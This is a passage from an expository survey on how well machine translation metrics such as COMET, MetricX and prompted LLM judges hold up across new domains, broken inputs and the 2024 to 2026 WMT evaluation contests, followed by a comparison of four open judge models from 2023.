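Most of COMET's training data comes from direct assessment, in which an annotator gives each translated segment (usually a sentence) a number from 0 to 100. Some annotators are stricter than others, so developers usually rescale the ratings before training. For annotator $a$, with mean rating $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, a rating $h$ becomes

$$z = \frac{h-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

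Many versions of COMET then train on a second, smaller set of ratings made with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Annotators highlight each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or wrong term, and a severity. The usual scoring formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores −7. Writing "organization" for "organizations" is typically minor because readers can correct it themselves. Some versions of MQM add a critical level above major, for errors such as turning "1.3 degrees" into "1,300 degrees".

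MQM is slow and needs experts. Error span annotation (ESA) was introduced in 2024 as a compromise. Annotators highlight errors, mark each as minor or major, and give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, but they don't sort the errors into detailed categories. WMT (2026) now uses a contrastive form, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document together. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), scores go up in steps of 5, and a translation that needs "light proofreading" gets between 65 and 80.

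Even careful annotators disagree a lot. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the total MQM scores of professional raters with similar workloads varied by up to 20% around the mean for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared repeated rounds of ESA on WMT data from 2025. The overlap between the errors highlighted in two rounds was 0.45, where 1 means identical highlights.

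### The biomedical test

In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran the first clear test of COMET on an unfamiliar subject. They took 21 systems' translations of biomedical abstracts, in 11 language pairs, from a 2021 WMT contest. Linguists with experience of medical texts annotated about 25,000 segments with MQM. The original references came from the biomedical papers, whose authors may not have been native speakers and may have used machine translation, so Zouhar and colleagues paid for new references and had other linguists check and correct them.

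To show that the biomedical domain was different, the researchers measured how much vocabulary it shared with the four domains in WMT's 2022 data. Its average overlap was 0.436, compared with 0.486 for news. This is thin evidence, because news and e-commerce, both WMT domains, had an overlap of only 0.349 with each other, which is less than either had with the biomedical texts. The translation errors differed more clearly. Annotators found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% in the WMT data, but the errors they found were more often major or critical (52% compared with 26%).

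Comparing the correlations directly is misleading because so many segments are perfect. Two segments without errors have tied human scores, and such ties make up about 52% of biomedical pairs and 20% of WMT pairs. With the tau formula given earlier, a metric that never gave two segments the same score could reach at most about 0.69 on the biomedical data and 0.89 on the WMT data, even if it ordered all the untied pairs correctly.

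Zouhar and colleagues dealt with this by measuring each metric's lead over three surface metrics with no trained weights: BLEU, chrF (which counts shared character sequences) and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference). They assumed that changing domain would not affect these three, so a trained metric that adapted well should keep its lead. The table shows segment-level Kendall's tau.

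| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| *Pretrained, not trained on ratings* | | | | |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Prism, without reference | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
| *Prompted judge* | | | | |
| GEMBA, with reference | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
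| *Trained on WMT ratings* | | | | |
| COMET 2021, direct assessment only | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, with MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET 2022, direct assessment only | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| COMET 2021, without reference | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| UniTE | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.159 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

Prism measures how probable a translation is under a multilingual translation model, and UniTE is another metric trained on ratings. The seven metrics trained on WMT ratings, including a smaller COMET model not shown here, led the surface metrics by an average of 0.144 on WMT data and 0.052 on biomedical data, a drop of almost two thirds. The three pretrained metrics not trained on these ratings increased their average lead from 0.043 to 0.077.

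COMET still had the highest correlation of the metrics tested on the biomedical texts, so it was still the best choice among them. But which version of COMET is best depends on the domain. The version with extra MQM training did best on WMT data, but on the biomedical texts it did worse than both versions trained only on direct assessment.

GEMBA, the prompted judge, doesn't fit the pattern, because it lost its entire lead even though it was never trained on WMT ratings. Zouhar and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company that built its closed model knows what that model was trained on. Still, the result shows that avoiding WMT ratings doesn't guarantee that a metric will work on biomedical text.

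### Looking for the cause

A weak result on biomedical text could come from the pretrained model, which may have seen little medical writing, or from the training on ratings. Zouhar and colleagues tested both explanations on three language pairs.

Researchers first trained XLM-RoBERTa further on medical text and rebuilt two metrics with it. The correlation of BERTScore, which uses the model directly, rose from 0.227 to 0.243 on the biomedical data. The extra training did not help COMET, which trains the model on WMT ratings afterwards, and its correlation slipped from 0.287 to 0.282.

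The researchers also retrained COMET for different lengths of time to test whether it started out as a good biomedical metric and got worse with training. They saw no sharp fall and concluded that it had been weak throughout. Their results do show a slow decline, though. After one pass through the direct assessments, COMET's correlation was 0.324 on WMT data and 0.282 on biomedical data. After eight passes, these had fallen to 0.311 and 0.240, so the additional training lowered the correlation more in the unfamiliar domain.

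The most practical experiment added biomedical ratings to COMET's training:

| Biomedical ratings added | Tau on WMT | Tau on biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.334 | 0.287 |
| 100 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| 1,000 | 0.317 | 0.313 |
| 2,000 | 0.314 | 0.316 |
| 6,000 | 0.297 | 0.328 |

Training on a thousand ratings closed more than half of the gap between the two starting figures, so COMET's design can handle biomedical text. But with 6,000 new ratings, COMET gained 0.041 on biomedical text and lost 0.037 on WMT text, which suggests that a developer who needs it for both should keep some of the old ratings in the training data.

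Part of the gain may come from COMET learning the annotators' habits or the translation systems' typical errors, rather than biomedical language. Zouhar and colleagues divided the data by document, so the training and test sets contained output from the same systems, rated by the same pool of two to four annotators per language pair.

The main comparison, between the WMT and biomedical test sets, has a similar weakness. The two sets had different translation systems and annotators, and the WMT set covered three language pairs while the biomedical set covered eleven. Subtracting the surface metrics' scores removes the effects of some of these differences, but only if they affect surface and trained metrics equally.

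### The same systems and annotators in every domain

In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies of unfamiliar domains couldn't show how much of a drop in metric performance came from the domain itself, because the systems, annotators or evaluation conditions had changed with it. Their dataset, CD-ESA, keeps these other factors constant. The same six systems translated texts from every domain, and the same people annotated all the translations within each language pair. The dataset contains 18,800 error span annotations across three language pairs, covering one domain that was in the metrics' training data (news) and two technical domains that were not.

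Most of the metrics' apparent robustness across domains disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for disagreement between annotators. Without that adjustment, the metrics' segment-level agreement with annotators was as high as 0.69 and stayed surprisingly steady across domains.

A standard result in statistics shows how human disagreement can hide a metric's decline. If annotators' errors are independent of the metric's, the correlation that a researcher observes is

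$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the metric's correlation with the quality that annotators would agree on if their errors averaged out, and $R$ is the share of the variance in the ratings that reflects this quality. Suppose that a metric has a true correlation of 0.75 on news and 0.58 on chemistry, and that annotators are less consistent on news, with $R$ at 0.49 against 0.81. The researcher observes 0.53 and 0.52 and concludes that the subject makes no difference. Averaging three independent annotators per segment raises the figures to 0.65 and 0.56, and the gap appears.

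Those numbers are invented, but in the real data averaging raised agreement between annotators by up to 0.11. Averaging helps because people's errors are largely independent. In their summary of the work in *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) contrast this with metrics, whose errors tend to be correlated. If a metric consistently scores one system's phrasing too low, scoring more of that system's translations will not remove the bias.

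Schmidt and colleagues report that the weaknesses of metrics were most visible in the chemical domain, where agreement was 0.78 to 0.83 against 0.96. The wording of their abstract implies that the lower figures are for metrics and the higher one is for people. All three are above the segment-level maximum of 0.69, so they probably describe the ranking of whole systems. If they are pairwise accuracies, the evidence is weaker than 18,800 annotations would suggest. Six systems make only 15 pairs per language pair, or 45 in total, so metrics would have ranked six to eight fewer pairs correctly than people did.

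They advise comparing a metric's agreement with people against people's agreement with each other in the same domain. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) had made a similar recommendation for metrics that find individual errors. With only one annotator per text, the ranking of the best metrics could change depending on which annotator was chosen.

Zouhar and colleagues found a loss of reliability that may have come partly from new systems and annotators, but Schmidt and colleagues still found a loss after keeping both fixed. We can therefore be fairly confident that current translation metrics are less reliable on some technical subjects than their WMT results suggest. Only the biomedical experiments provide evidence that training on WMT ratings causes the loss, and three technical domains are too few to predict how large it would be in a fourth.

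### Product text and social media

Localisation companies, which translate software menus, manuals and product lists, have a harder version of the problem. Hämmerl and colleagues, working with the translation company LILT, tested COMETKiwi on pairs of a machine translation and the same translation after a human editor had corrected it. COMETKiwi picked the corrected version only slightly more often than chance, and a prompted judge based on GPT-4.1 did worse.

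The change of subject is only part of the reason. An edited translation is often nearly identical to the unedited version, and small differences in quality are hard for any metric to detect. Editors also make stylistic changes that another editor might not. But further training on 10,000 to 20,000 examples from the new domain, less than 1% of the size of COMETKiwi's original training data, produced clear gains. On the company's data and a public dataset, the methods that learned from pairs raised accuracy by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points.

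Learning from pairs alone made COMETKiwi better at choosing between translations of the same sentence but worse at ranking translations of different sentences. The loss only required it to score the edited version slightly above the original, which it did by squeezing its scores into a narrow band. Hämmerl and colleagues fixed most of this by also training it on numerical scores, which they computed from the similarity between each machine translation and its edited version.

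COMETKiwi missed some errors because its tokeniser, which divides text into pieces for the model, erased the difference between the correct and incorrect versions. For example, French typography puts a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, but COMETKiwi gave a translation with the space and one without it the same score, 84.83. On a public test of such details, the original COMETKiwi chose correctly in 30.1% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. A new tokeniser and training on thousands of artificial examples raised this to 86.1%, although accuracy on ordinary edits dropped somewhat.

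Metrics do even worse when the rating criteria change along with the domain. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings for 1,444 Chinese–English translations of social media posts. COMETKiwi had a Pearson correlation of 0.21 with the ratings, and xCOMET, a newer relative that also marks errors, had 0.06. The raters judged cultural appropriateness and format as well as accuracy, so the low correlations reflect both unfamiliar slang and criteria that neither metric was trained to apply.

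### Empty lines and the wrong language

Changing the subject is a fairly gentle test, because the metric still receives a real attempt at a translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the 2022 versions of COMET and COMETKiwi on inputs that were probably absent from their training data, including empty translations. An empty translation scores 0 under BLEU and would also score 0 under the guidelines for direct assessment. COMET gave empty English–German translations an average of 0.335 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.837 for a real system. From German to English, COMETKiwi scored 8 of a real system's 550 translations below an empty line.

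Output in the wrong language is more dangerous because its score can look normal. When Zouhar, Chen and colleagues replaced Ukrainian translations with Russian ones, COMET's average fell only from 0.832 to 0.807, while unrelated sentences in correct Ukrainian scored 0.472. COMET's encoder is trained to represent meaning across languages. This lets COMET compare a translation with its source, but it also means the score drops only slightly when a chatbot answers in a neighbouring language. COMETKiwi has no reference translation to show which language the user wanted.

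Newer metrics have not entirely solved this. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted human references in several ways and checked whether metrics rated the corrupted versions worse. The largest version of xCOMET rated a reference in the wrong language better than the clean one in 12% of cases, and MetricX-24, another trained metric, did so in 14%. Metrics that count shared characters or words catch this error easily. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues recommend running a language detector first and setting the score of empty or wrong-language output to 0 before averaging.

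COMET also learns which scores are usual for a given kind of input. Retraining it without the best-rated quarter of English–Chinese translations lowered its average score for a fixed set of translations in that language pair from 0.770 to 0.751. Removing the worst-rated quarter instead raised the average to 0.789. Because scores depend on the ratings in the training data for each language pair, a COMET score of 0.8 in one pair cannot be compared with 0.8 in another.

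In a more artificial experiment, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues put the year of the WMT contest in front of every training translation and retrained COMET. Average human ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. The retrained COMET scored the same test translations 0.737 when they were labelled 2019 and 0.749 when they were labelled 2021. The researchers say it also predicted further improvement in later years, but its scores for the labels 2022 to 2025 were all slightly below its score for 2021. The experiment does show that if the text contains a clue about when a system was built, COMET will use it as a substitute for judging the translation.

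Even with fixed weights, COMET's scores can change with the software that runs it. An outdated version of the package scored one system's English–Chinese translations at 0.911, while the current version scored them at 0.862. Reducing the precision of the model's numbers to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, lowered COMET's accuracy in ranking pairs of English–German systems from 88.5% to 38.5%. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues examined 417 papers and found at least 50 that reported COMET scores without identifying the model used.

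## Translation metrics and the strongest systems, 2024 to 2026

In data from the 2022 and 2023 WMT contests, annotators found no errors in 19% to 63% of the translations, depending on the dataset. Someone choosing between strong systems therefore needs a metric that can pick the best of several good translations, not just separate good ones from bad. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas et al., 2024) found that most of the leading metrics did this poorly.

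### Comparing translations of the same text

A typical segment-level test pools the translations of many source texts and computes one correlation. This rewards a metric for giving lower scores to texts that are hard to translate. Suppose three systems get MQM scores of 0, −1 and −2 on an easy sentence and −12, −14 and −16 on a difficult one. A metric gives 0.9 to every translation of the easy sentence and 0.4 to every translation of the difficult one. Its scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the human scores, even though it cannot rank the three systems on either sentence.

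Agrawal and colleagues therefore computed the correlation separately for each source text, across the systems' translations of it, and averaged the results. They then repeated this for the sources that every system had translated without a major error. To rule out an effect of sample size, they drew random samples of matching size for the other conditions. The table shows Spearman correlations (Pearson's $r$ applied to ranks) for English–German data from 2023.

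| Metric | All sources pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
| BERTScore | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.134 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

COMET's lead over BLEU shrank from 0.39 to 0.16 when the translations had the same source, and to 0.06 when they were also all good. Part of the last drop comes from the narrow range of quality, since every translation in that group scored above −5 and many were tied. But GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, reached 0.37 on the same translations, while COMET reached 0.20. Noise in the human scores therefore cannot be the whole reason for COMET's low result, because the scores contained differences that a better evaluator could detect.

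The drop for good translations varied in size. COMET fell from 0.32 to 0.18 for Chinese–English in 2023, but only from 0.36 to 0.31 for English–German in 2022.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the low correlations. Developers train most metrics to predict the rating of one translation at a time, so the training includes no comparisons between alternatives. But developers also use metrics to choose among several candidate translations of the same sentence, where the correlations were low.

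### Recognising a translation without errors

For medical or legal texts, whether a translation is safe to use may matter more than which translation is best. To test metrics for this use, Agrawal and colleagues rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 and checked whether translations without errors scored at least 0.99. Nine of the 15 metrics, including BLEURT and COMET, scored them lower. A user could choose a lower threshold for these metrics, so the result mostly shows that a high COMET score has no fixed meaning such as "no errors".

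Among the metrics that used the top of the scale, MetricX and the smaller xCOMET model failed to give top scores to many error-free translations, but the top scores they gave were more often right. MaTESe, which marks individual errors, gave top scores to more of the error-free translations but was wrong more often. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance between the two for every language pair, but it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4's own translations even when annotators had found errors in them.

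### The 2025 contest

WMT's organisers deliberately made the 2025 test difficult by using a model to select source texts that were likely to be hard to translate, as Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The segments were mostly paragraph-length. The test covered 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems for each. Annotators rated only the half of the texts on which the systems differed most.

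To compare rankings of whole systems, the organisers used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For systems $i$ and $j$, a significance test on the human scores gives a value $p^{h}_{ij}$. It is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if $j$ is clearly better and around 0.5 if neither is. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^{m}_{ij}$, and SPA is one minus the average difference over all $n$ pairs of systems:

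$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^{h}_{ij} - p^{m}_{ij}\right|$$

At segment level, they compared only translations of the same source, which avoids the pooling problem. The score is the share of pairs on which the evaluator and the annotator agree about which translation is better, or that the two are tied. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| Evaluator | Type | System level | Segment level |
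|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Prompted judge | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Vector similarity, no training on ratings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Vector similarity, no training on ratings | 0.770 | 0.553 |
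| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET (2022) | Trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Large prompted judges were best at ranking systems. The three best evaluators of single segments were reference-based metrics not trained on ratings, so trained metrics led at neither level. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs further analysis.

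Ties may explain why some prompted judges did so badly on single segments. The organisers included a probe called Sentinel-src, which predicts quality from the source text alone. It therefore gives all translations of a text the same score and is right only when the annotator's scores are also tied. It scored 0.193, so about 19% of the pairs were tied. An evaluator that ordered pairs at random and never gave a tie would therefore score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, so it probably gave the same score to many pairs that the annotator scored differently. Averaging over many segments removes most such ties, which would explain how the same judge could rank systems well.

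The trained metrics had a different handicap, because developers had tuned some of the translation systems on automatic metrics, which can raise the metric's score more than the quality. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose one. When Lavie and colleagues kept only the systems that were unlikely to have been tuned on metrics, COMET's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Its deficit against chrF, a simple character-matching metric, shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, and its deficit against GPT-4.1, the best prompted judge, shrank from 0.140 to 0.070. Tuning therefore accounts for most of COMET's deficit against chrF but only about half of its deficit against GPT-4.1.

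Simple metrics depended heavily on good references. Annotators ranked the human reference above all the translation systems in five language pairs, but in the middle of the field in three others, such as English–Chinese, where it came between 11th and 13th out of 19. YiSi-1's system-level score was 0.16 lower in those three pairs than in the five, chrF's was 0.15 lower, and COMET's was only 0.04 lower. Several prompted judges that used no reference scored 0.14 to 0.20 higher in the three pairs than in the five. The two groups of languages differ in other ways, but the pattern fits Reiter's argument that comparison with a reference stops making sense once the systems write better than the reference translator.

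### Variation between languages

Some of the largest differences between human and evaluator scores came from output in the wrong language or script. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study by researchers at Apple, about 60% of the English–Egyptian Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators scored these translations 0, but the prompted judges gave them high scores despite instructions to score the wrong variant as 0.

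Lavie and colleagues measured how well evaluators detected catastrophic translations, meaning those with human scores below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations found with the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic, using the best possible threshold for each evaluator. For Egyptian Arabic, a second annotator scored 98% and COMET 79%. But if about 60% of the translations were catastrophic, flagging every translation would score about 75%, so COMET would have added little. For Serbian, where some systems used the Latin script instead of Cyrillic, a second annotator scored 86%, Claude 4 73% and COMET 42%.

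Averages over languages can also mislead when equally good translations get different scores depending on the language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested for this bias using artificial translations of controlled quality and found it in nine representative metrics.

### Retraining on each year's ratings

Machine translation researchers usually address quality drift by collecting ratings of new systems every year and training the next version of a metric on those ratings. Google, for example, has released versions of MetricX in several consecutive years. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that entered the 2025 contest.

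MetricX-25 is built on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, which was turned from a text generator into an encoder. The metric averages the vectors of all the input tokens and converts the result into a single score. Earlier versions used mT5-XXL, an older model with 13 billion parameters. Gemma 3 is no larger, but it covers more languages and accepts much longer inputs.

The model first trained on direct assessments collected at WMT between 2015 and 2023, rescaled to even out differences between annotators. It then trained on MQM scores from 2020 to 2023, mixed equally with direct assessments. Both stages included some artificial bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source. The input included the names of the languages and a label for the type of score to predict, MQM or ESA. ESA was new and had only one year of ratings, so Juraska and colleagues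 used direct assessments as a substitute. They held out the 2024 ratings to choose the best version of the model.

On those 2024 ratings, the new version was better than MetricX-24 at judging segments but not consistently better at ranking systems:

| Language pair | Segment accuracy, 2024 version | Segment accuracy, 2025 version | System-level SPA, 2024 version | System-level SPA, 2025 version |
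|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53.2 | 55.5 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| English–Spanish | 68.5 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 53.9 | 57.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 |

Juraska and colleagues changed the base model, input format and training procedure together, and they ran each experiment only once, so these figures cannot show how much newer ratings helped. The 2025 contest also provides little evidence that newer ratings help. COMET's 2022 version, trained on ratings from 2020 or earlier, did about as well as MetricX-25 when references were available. Tuning translation systems on COMET may even have lowered COMET's performance in that comparison.

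Retraining also leaves a gap between the systems a metric is trained on and the newer ones it scores. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings of systems from 2023 or earlier but scored systems from 2025. Closing the gap would require human ratings much more often, which Juraska and colleagues consider infeasible when developers release new translation models every month.

The organisers struggle to keep up even the yearly routine. In 2026, WMT dropped English–Korean from the evaluation contest because it could not get human ratings for it, and asked entrants with limited computing power to concentrate on eight of the remaining 21 language pairs. The Apple researchers cite work in which AI assistance cut the annotation budget by 24%, partly by filtering out segments without errors. But any errors the filter misses will also be missing from the ratings used to train and test the next metrics.

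The rating method has changed almost as often as the systems. WMT moved from direct assessment to MQM and ESA, and in 2026 to contrastive ESA, for which developers had no large set of ratings to learn from. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe preparing a prompted judge for a new task in that year's contest, identifying error-free segments. They could not know which threshold score would best separate segments with and without errors under the new method. So they chose a prompt whose accuracy changed little when they moved the threshold, even though its peak accuracy on the old data was slightly lower. Scoring the full test set used 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens on GPT-5.4, but the judge needed no new training.

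### The 2026 contest

Prompted judges led at both levels in 2026, at least among the results that *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints from the official findings. The report introduces a family of translation models from the Chinese company Tencent and a prompted judge called TransRubric. The figures below are averages over the eight priority language pairs. The segment-level measure, new that year, takes pairs of translations and correlates the differences in their human scores with the differences in their metric scores.

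| Evaluator | Type | Segment level | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | Prompted judge using Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET (2022) | Trained on ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained on ratings | 0.540 | 0.822 |
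| BERTScore | Vector similarity, no training on ratings | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi (2022) | Trained on ratings, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The trained metrics in Tencent's selection date from 2022 and 2023, so the table compares the newest prompted judges with old trained metrics. It doesn't show how well a metric trained on recent ratings would have done. The subtitle of the official findings, "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", suggests that some much smaller evaluators came close to the leaders, but Tencent's selection doesn't show whether they did.

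The jump in the prompted judges' segment-level results since 2025 may have several causes. The judges were newer, and the measure had also changed. A correlation of differences penalises tied scores for similar translations less than a measure that counts every such tie as a full error. Annotators had also seen the competing translations together, which probably made their comparisons more consistent.

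TransRubric receives the source, the translation and any special instructions, and checks the translation against a written rubric. It lists each problem with its type and severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. The official Gemini entry, which used the same underlying model, scored 0.008 lower at segment level and 0.004 higher at system level, so the rubric added almost nothing to accuracy. Its benefit is the list of errors, which developers can use to find out what went wrong. Tencent ran TransRubric after the human ratings were available, while the official entrants had to submit their scores without them.

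Prompted judges don't need yearly retraining, but they have their own biases. For its main results, *Hy-MT3* averages TransRubric scores from two judge models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first among all the translation models with 94.1 points, two points ahead of the next. Under a different judge, based on GPT-OSS-120B, it came fourth, although the top scores were very close. This looks like GEMBA-MQM's bias toward GPT-4's translations, but one change in ranking is weak evidence.

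A prompted judge may also be biased towards a particular kind of translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini separately for accuracy, fluency and consistency. For Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese, the contest included both machine translations corrected by people and translations people wrote from scratch. FACET ranked the corrected translations first in both pairs and those written from scratch 15th. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the judge may have penalised the freer wording of a human translator. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to test either explanation.

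### Disagreement among annotators

People disagree most about the small errors that separate strong systems. The Apple researchers compared repeated rounds of human annotation using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the 2025 WMT scores was below that level in nearly every combination of language pair and subject. An exception was Egyptian Arabic, where annotators agreed because so many translations were in the wrong variant.

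Annotators agreed less about which minor errors were present (F1 of 0.23) than about which major ones were (0.32). On older data with long segments and detailed MQM annotation, two annotators' agreement about which segments were error-free had an F1 of only 0.10. In the 2025 data it was 0.47, which is still an unreliable standard for testing whether a metric can recognise a perfect translation.

Annotators nevertheless tended to agree with each other more than with a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 44 combinations of language pair and subject, their agreement with Gemini was significantly lower than their agreement with each other in 20 cases and significantly higher in eight. The Apple researchers warn that the eight cases don't prove a model can replace people, because a model can easily beat human agreement where that agreement is poor. In their English–Hindi and English–Thai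 data, two rounds of human scores had almost no agreement or even negative agreement, but Gemini agreed far better with one round than the other, so one of the rounds was probably faulty.

The annotators' expertise matters too. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) asked professional linguists to mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests. The table compares other annotators and evaluators with these experts. Ranking accuracy is the share of translation pairs that an annotator or evaluator puts in the same order as the experts, based on the errors marked.

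| Annotator or evaluator | Share of experts' errors found | Share of marked errors that experts also marked | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Fluent non-linguists, side by side | 39.3% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% |
| ORBIT-MC, three prompted models combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 69.3% |

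WMT's annotators found only about an eighth of the errors that an expert marked. Their low ranking accuracy may be partly an artefact, since annotators who mark few errors leave many pairs tied, and WMT's own rankings use the annotators' overall scores. Still, a metric trained to find errors from annotations like these may learn to ignore errors that an expert would mark. ORBIT-MC, built by Popov and colleagues, found more of the errors that experts marked than another expert did, at about a twentieth of the cost of expert annotation. Popov and colleagues chose its design using the same 600 translations, which probably makes it look somewhat better than it is.

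Disagreement between annotators limits what can be learned about any metric from a contest, since even a perfect metric would not fully agree with a single annotator. WMT collected a second set of ratings for most language pairs in 2025, but it arrived too late for a full analysis, so the main results compare every metric with a single set.

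## Four judge models of 2023 outside their own test sets

Translation metrics cover a single task, but chatbots answer questions about almost anything. By 2023, many researchers compared chatbots by asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two answers was better. This was expensive, and OpenAI could change the model at any time, which made results hard to reproduce. Four groups therefore trained smaller judges that anyone could download. These judges came close to GPT-4 on their own test sets and sometimes beat it, but they often did much worse when the task changed.

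### How the researchers built the judges

| | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Vicuna (7, 13 or 33 billion parameters) | LLaMA (7 billion), later Llama 2 (70 billion) | Llama 2 Chat (13 billion) | Llama 2 Chat (7 or 13 billion) |
| Instructions | Public instruction datasets | The Alpaca instruction dataset | Public preference datasets, mostly real user queries | Written by GPT-4 |
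| Responses | 11 open models | Five models of about 7 billion parameters | Various models in the same datasets | Written by GPT-4 |
| Labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, checked against human preferences | GPT-4 |
| Training examples | 100,000 pairs | 300,000 pairs | 3,436 pairs and 960 single responses | 100,000 single responses |
| Task | Score two responses side by side | Pick the better response or a tie | Compare two responses or score one | Score one response from 1 to 5 |

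Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, had GPT-4 score two answers to each question and explain the scores. JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so a user who needs only the scores can stop it there. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, used the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the teacher and discarded every pair of answers for which its verdict changed when their order was reversed.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) wrote 332 criteria for Auto-J, the judge model in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*. The criteria cover 58 kinds of request, such as planning and email writing. They gave GPT-4 these criteria to compare pairs of responses, and kept only the comparisons that matched an existing human preference. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's input because early versions that received them often just paraphrased them.

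Prometheus had the most artificial training data. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) chose each score first, from 1 to 5, then told GPT-4 to write responses that would deserve it, along with feedback explaining the score. Prometheus receives each response with a rubric and a reference answer, and writes feedback followed by a score.

Zhu and colleagues had already noticed that small changes in the input could make a judge perform worse. A version of JudgeLM trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 in 73.1% of cases when tested with them, while a version trained with reference answers reached 80.2%. The references helped only a judge that had been trained with them. Randomly leaving out some references during training fixed this, and the resulting judge reached 80.4% with references and 76.9% without.

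### Testing the judges on each other's data

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran the released versions of all four judges on each other's test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. They also tested the judges on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, except for the Prometheus test, where it shows the Pearson correlation with the target scores for rubrics that Prometheus had not seen in training.

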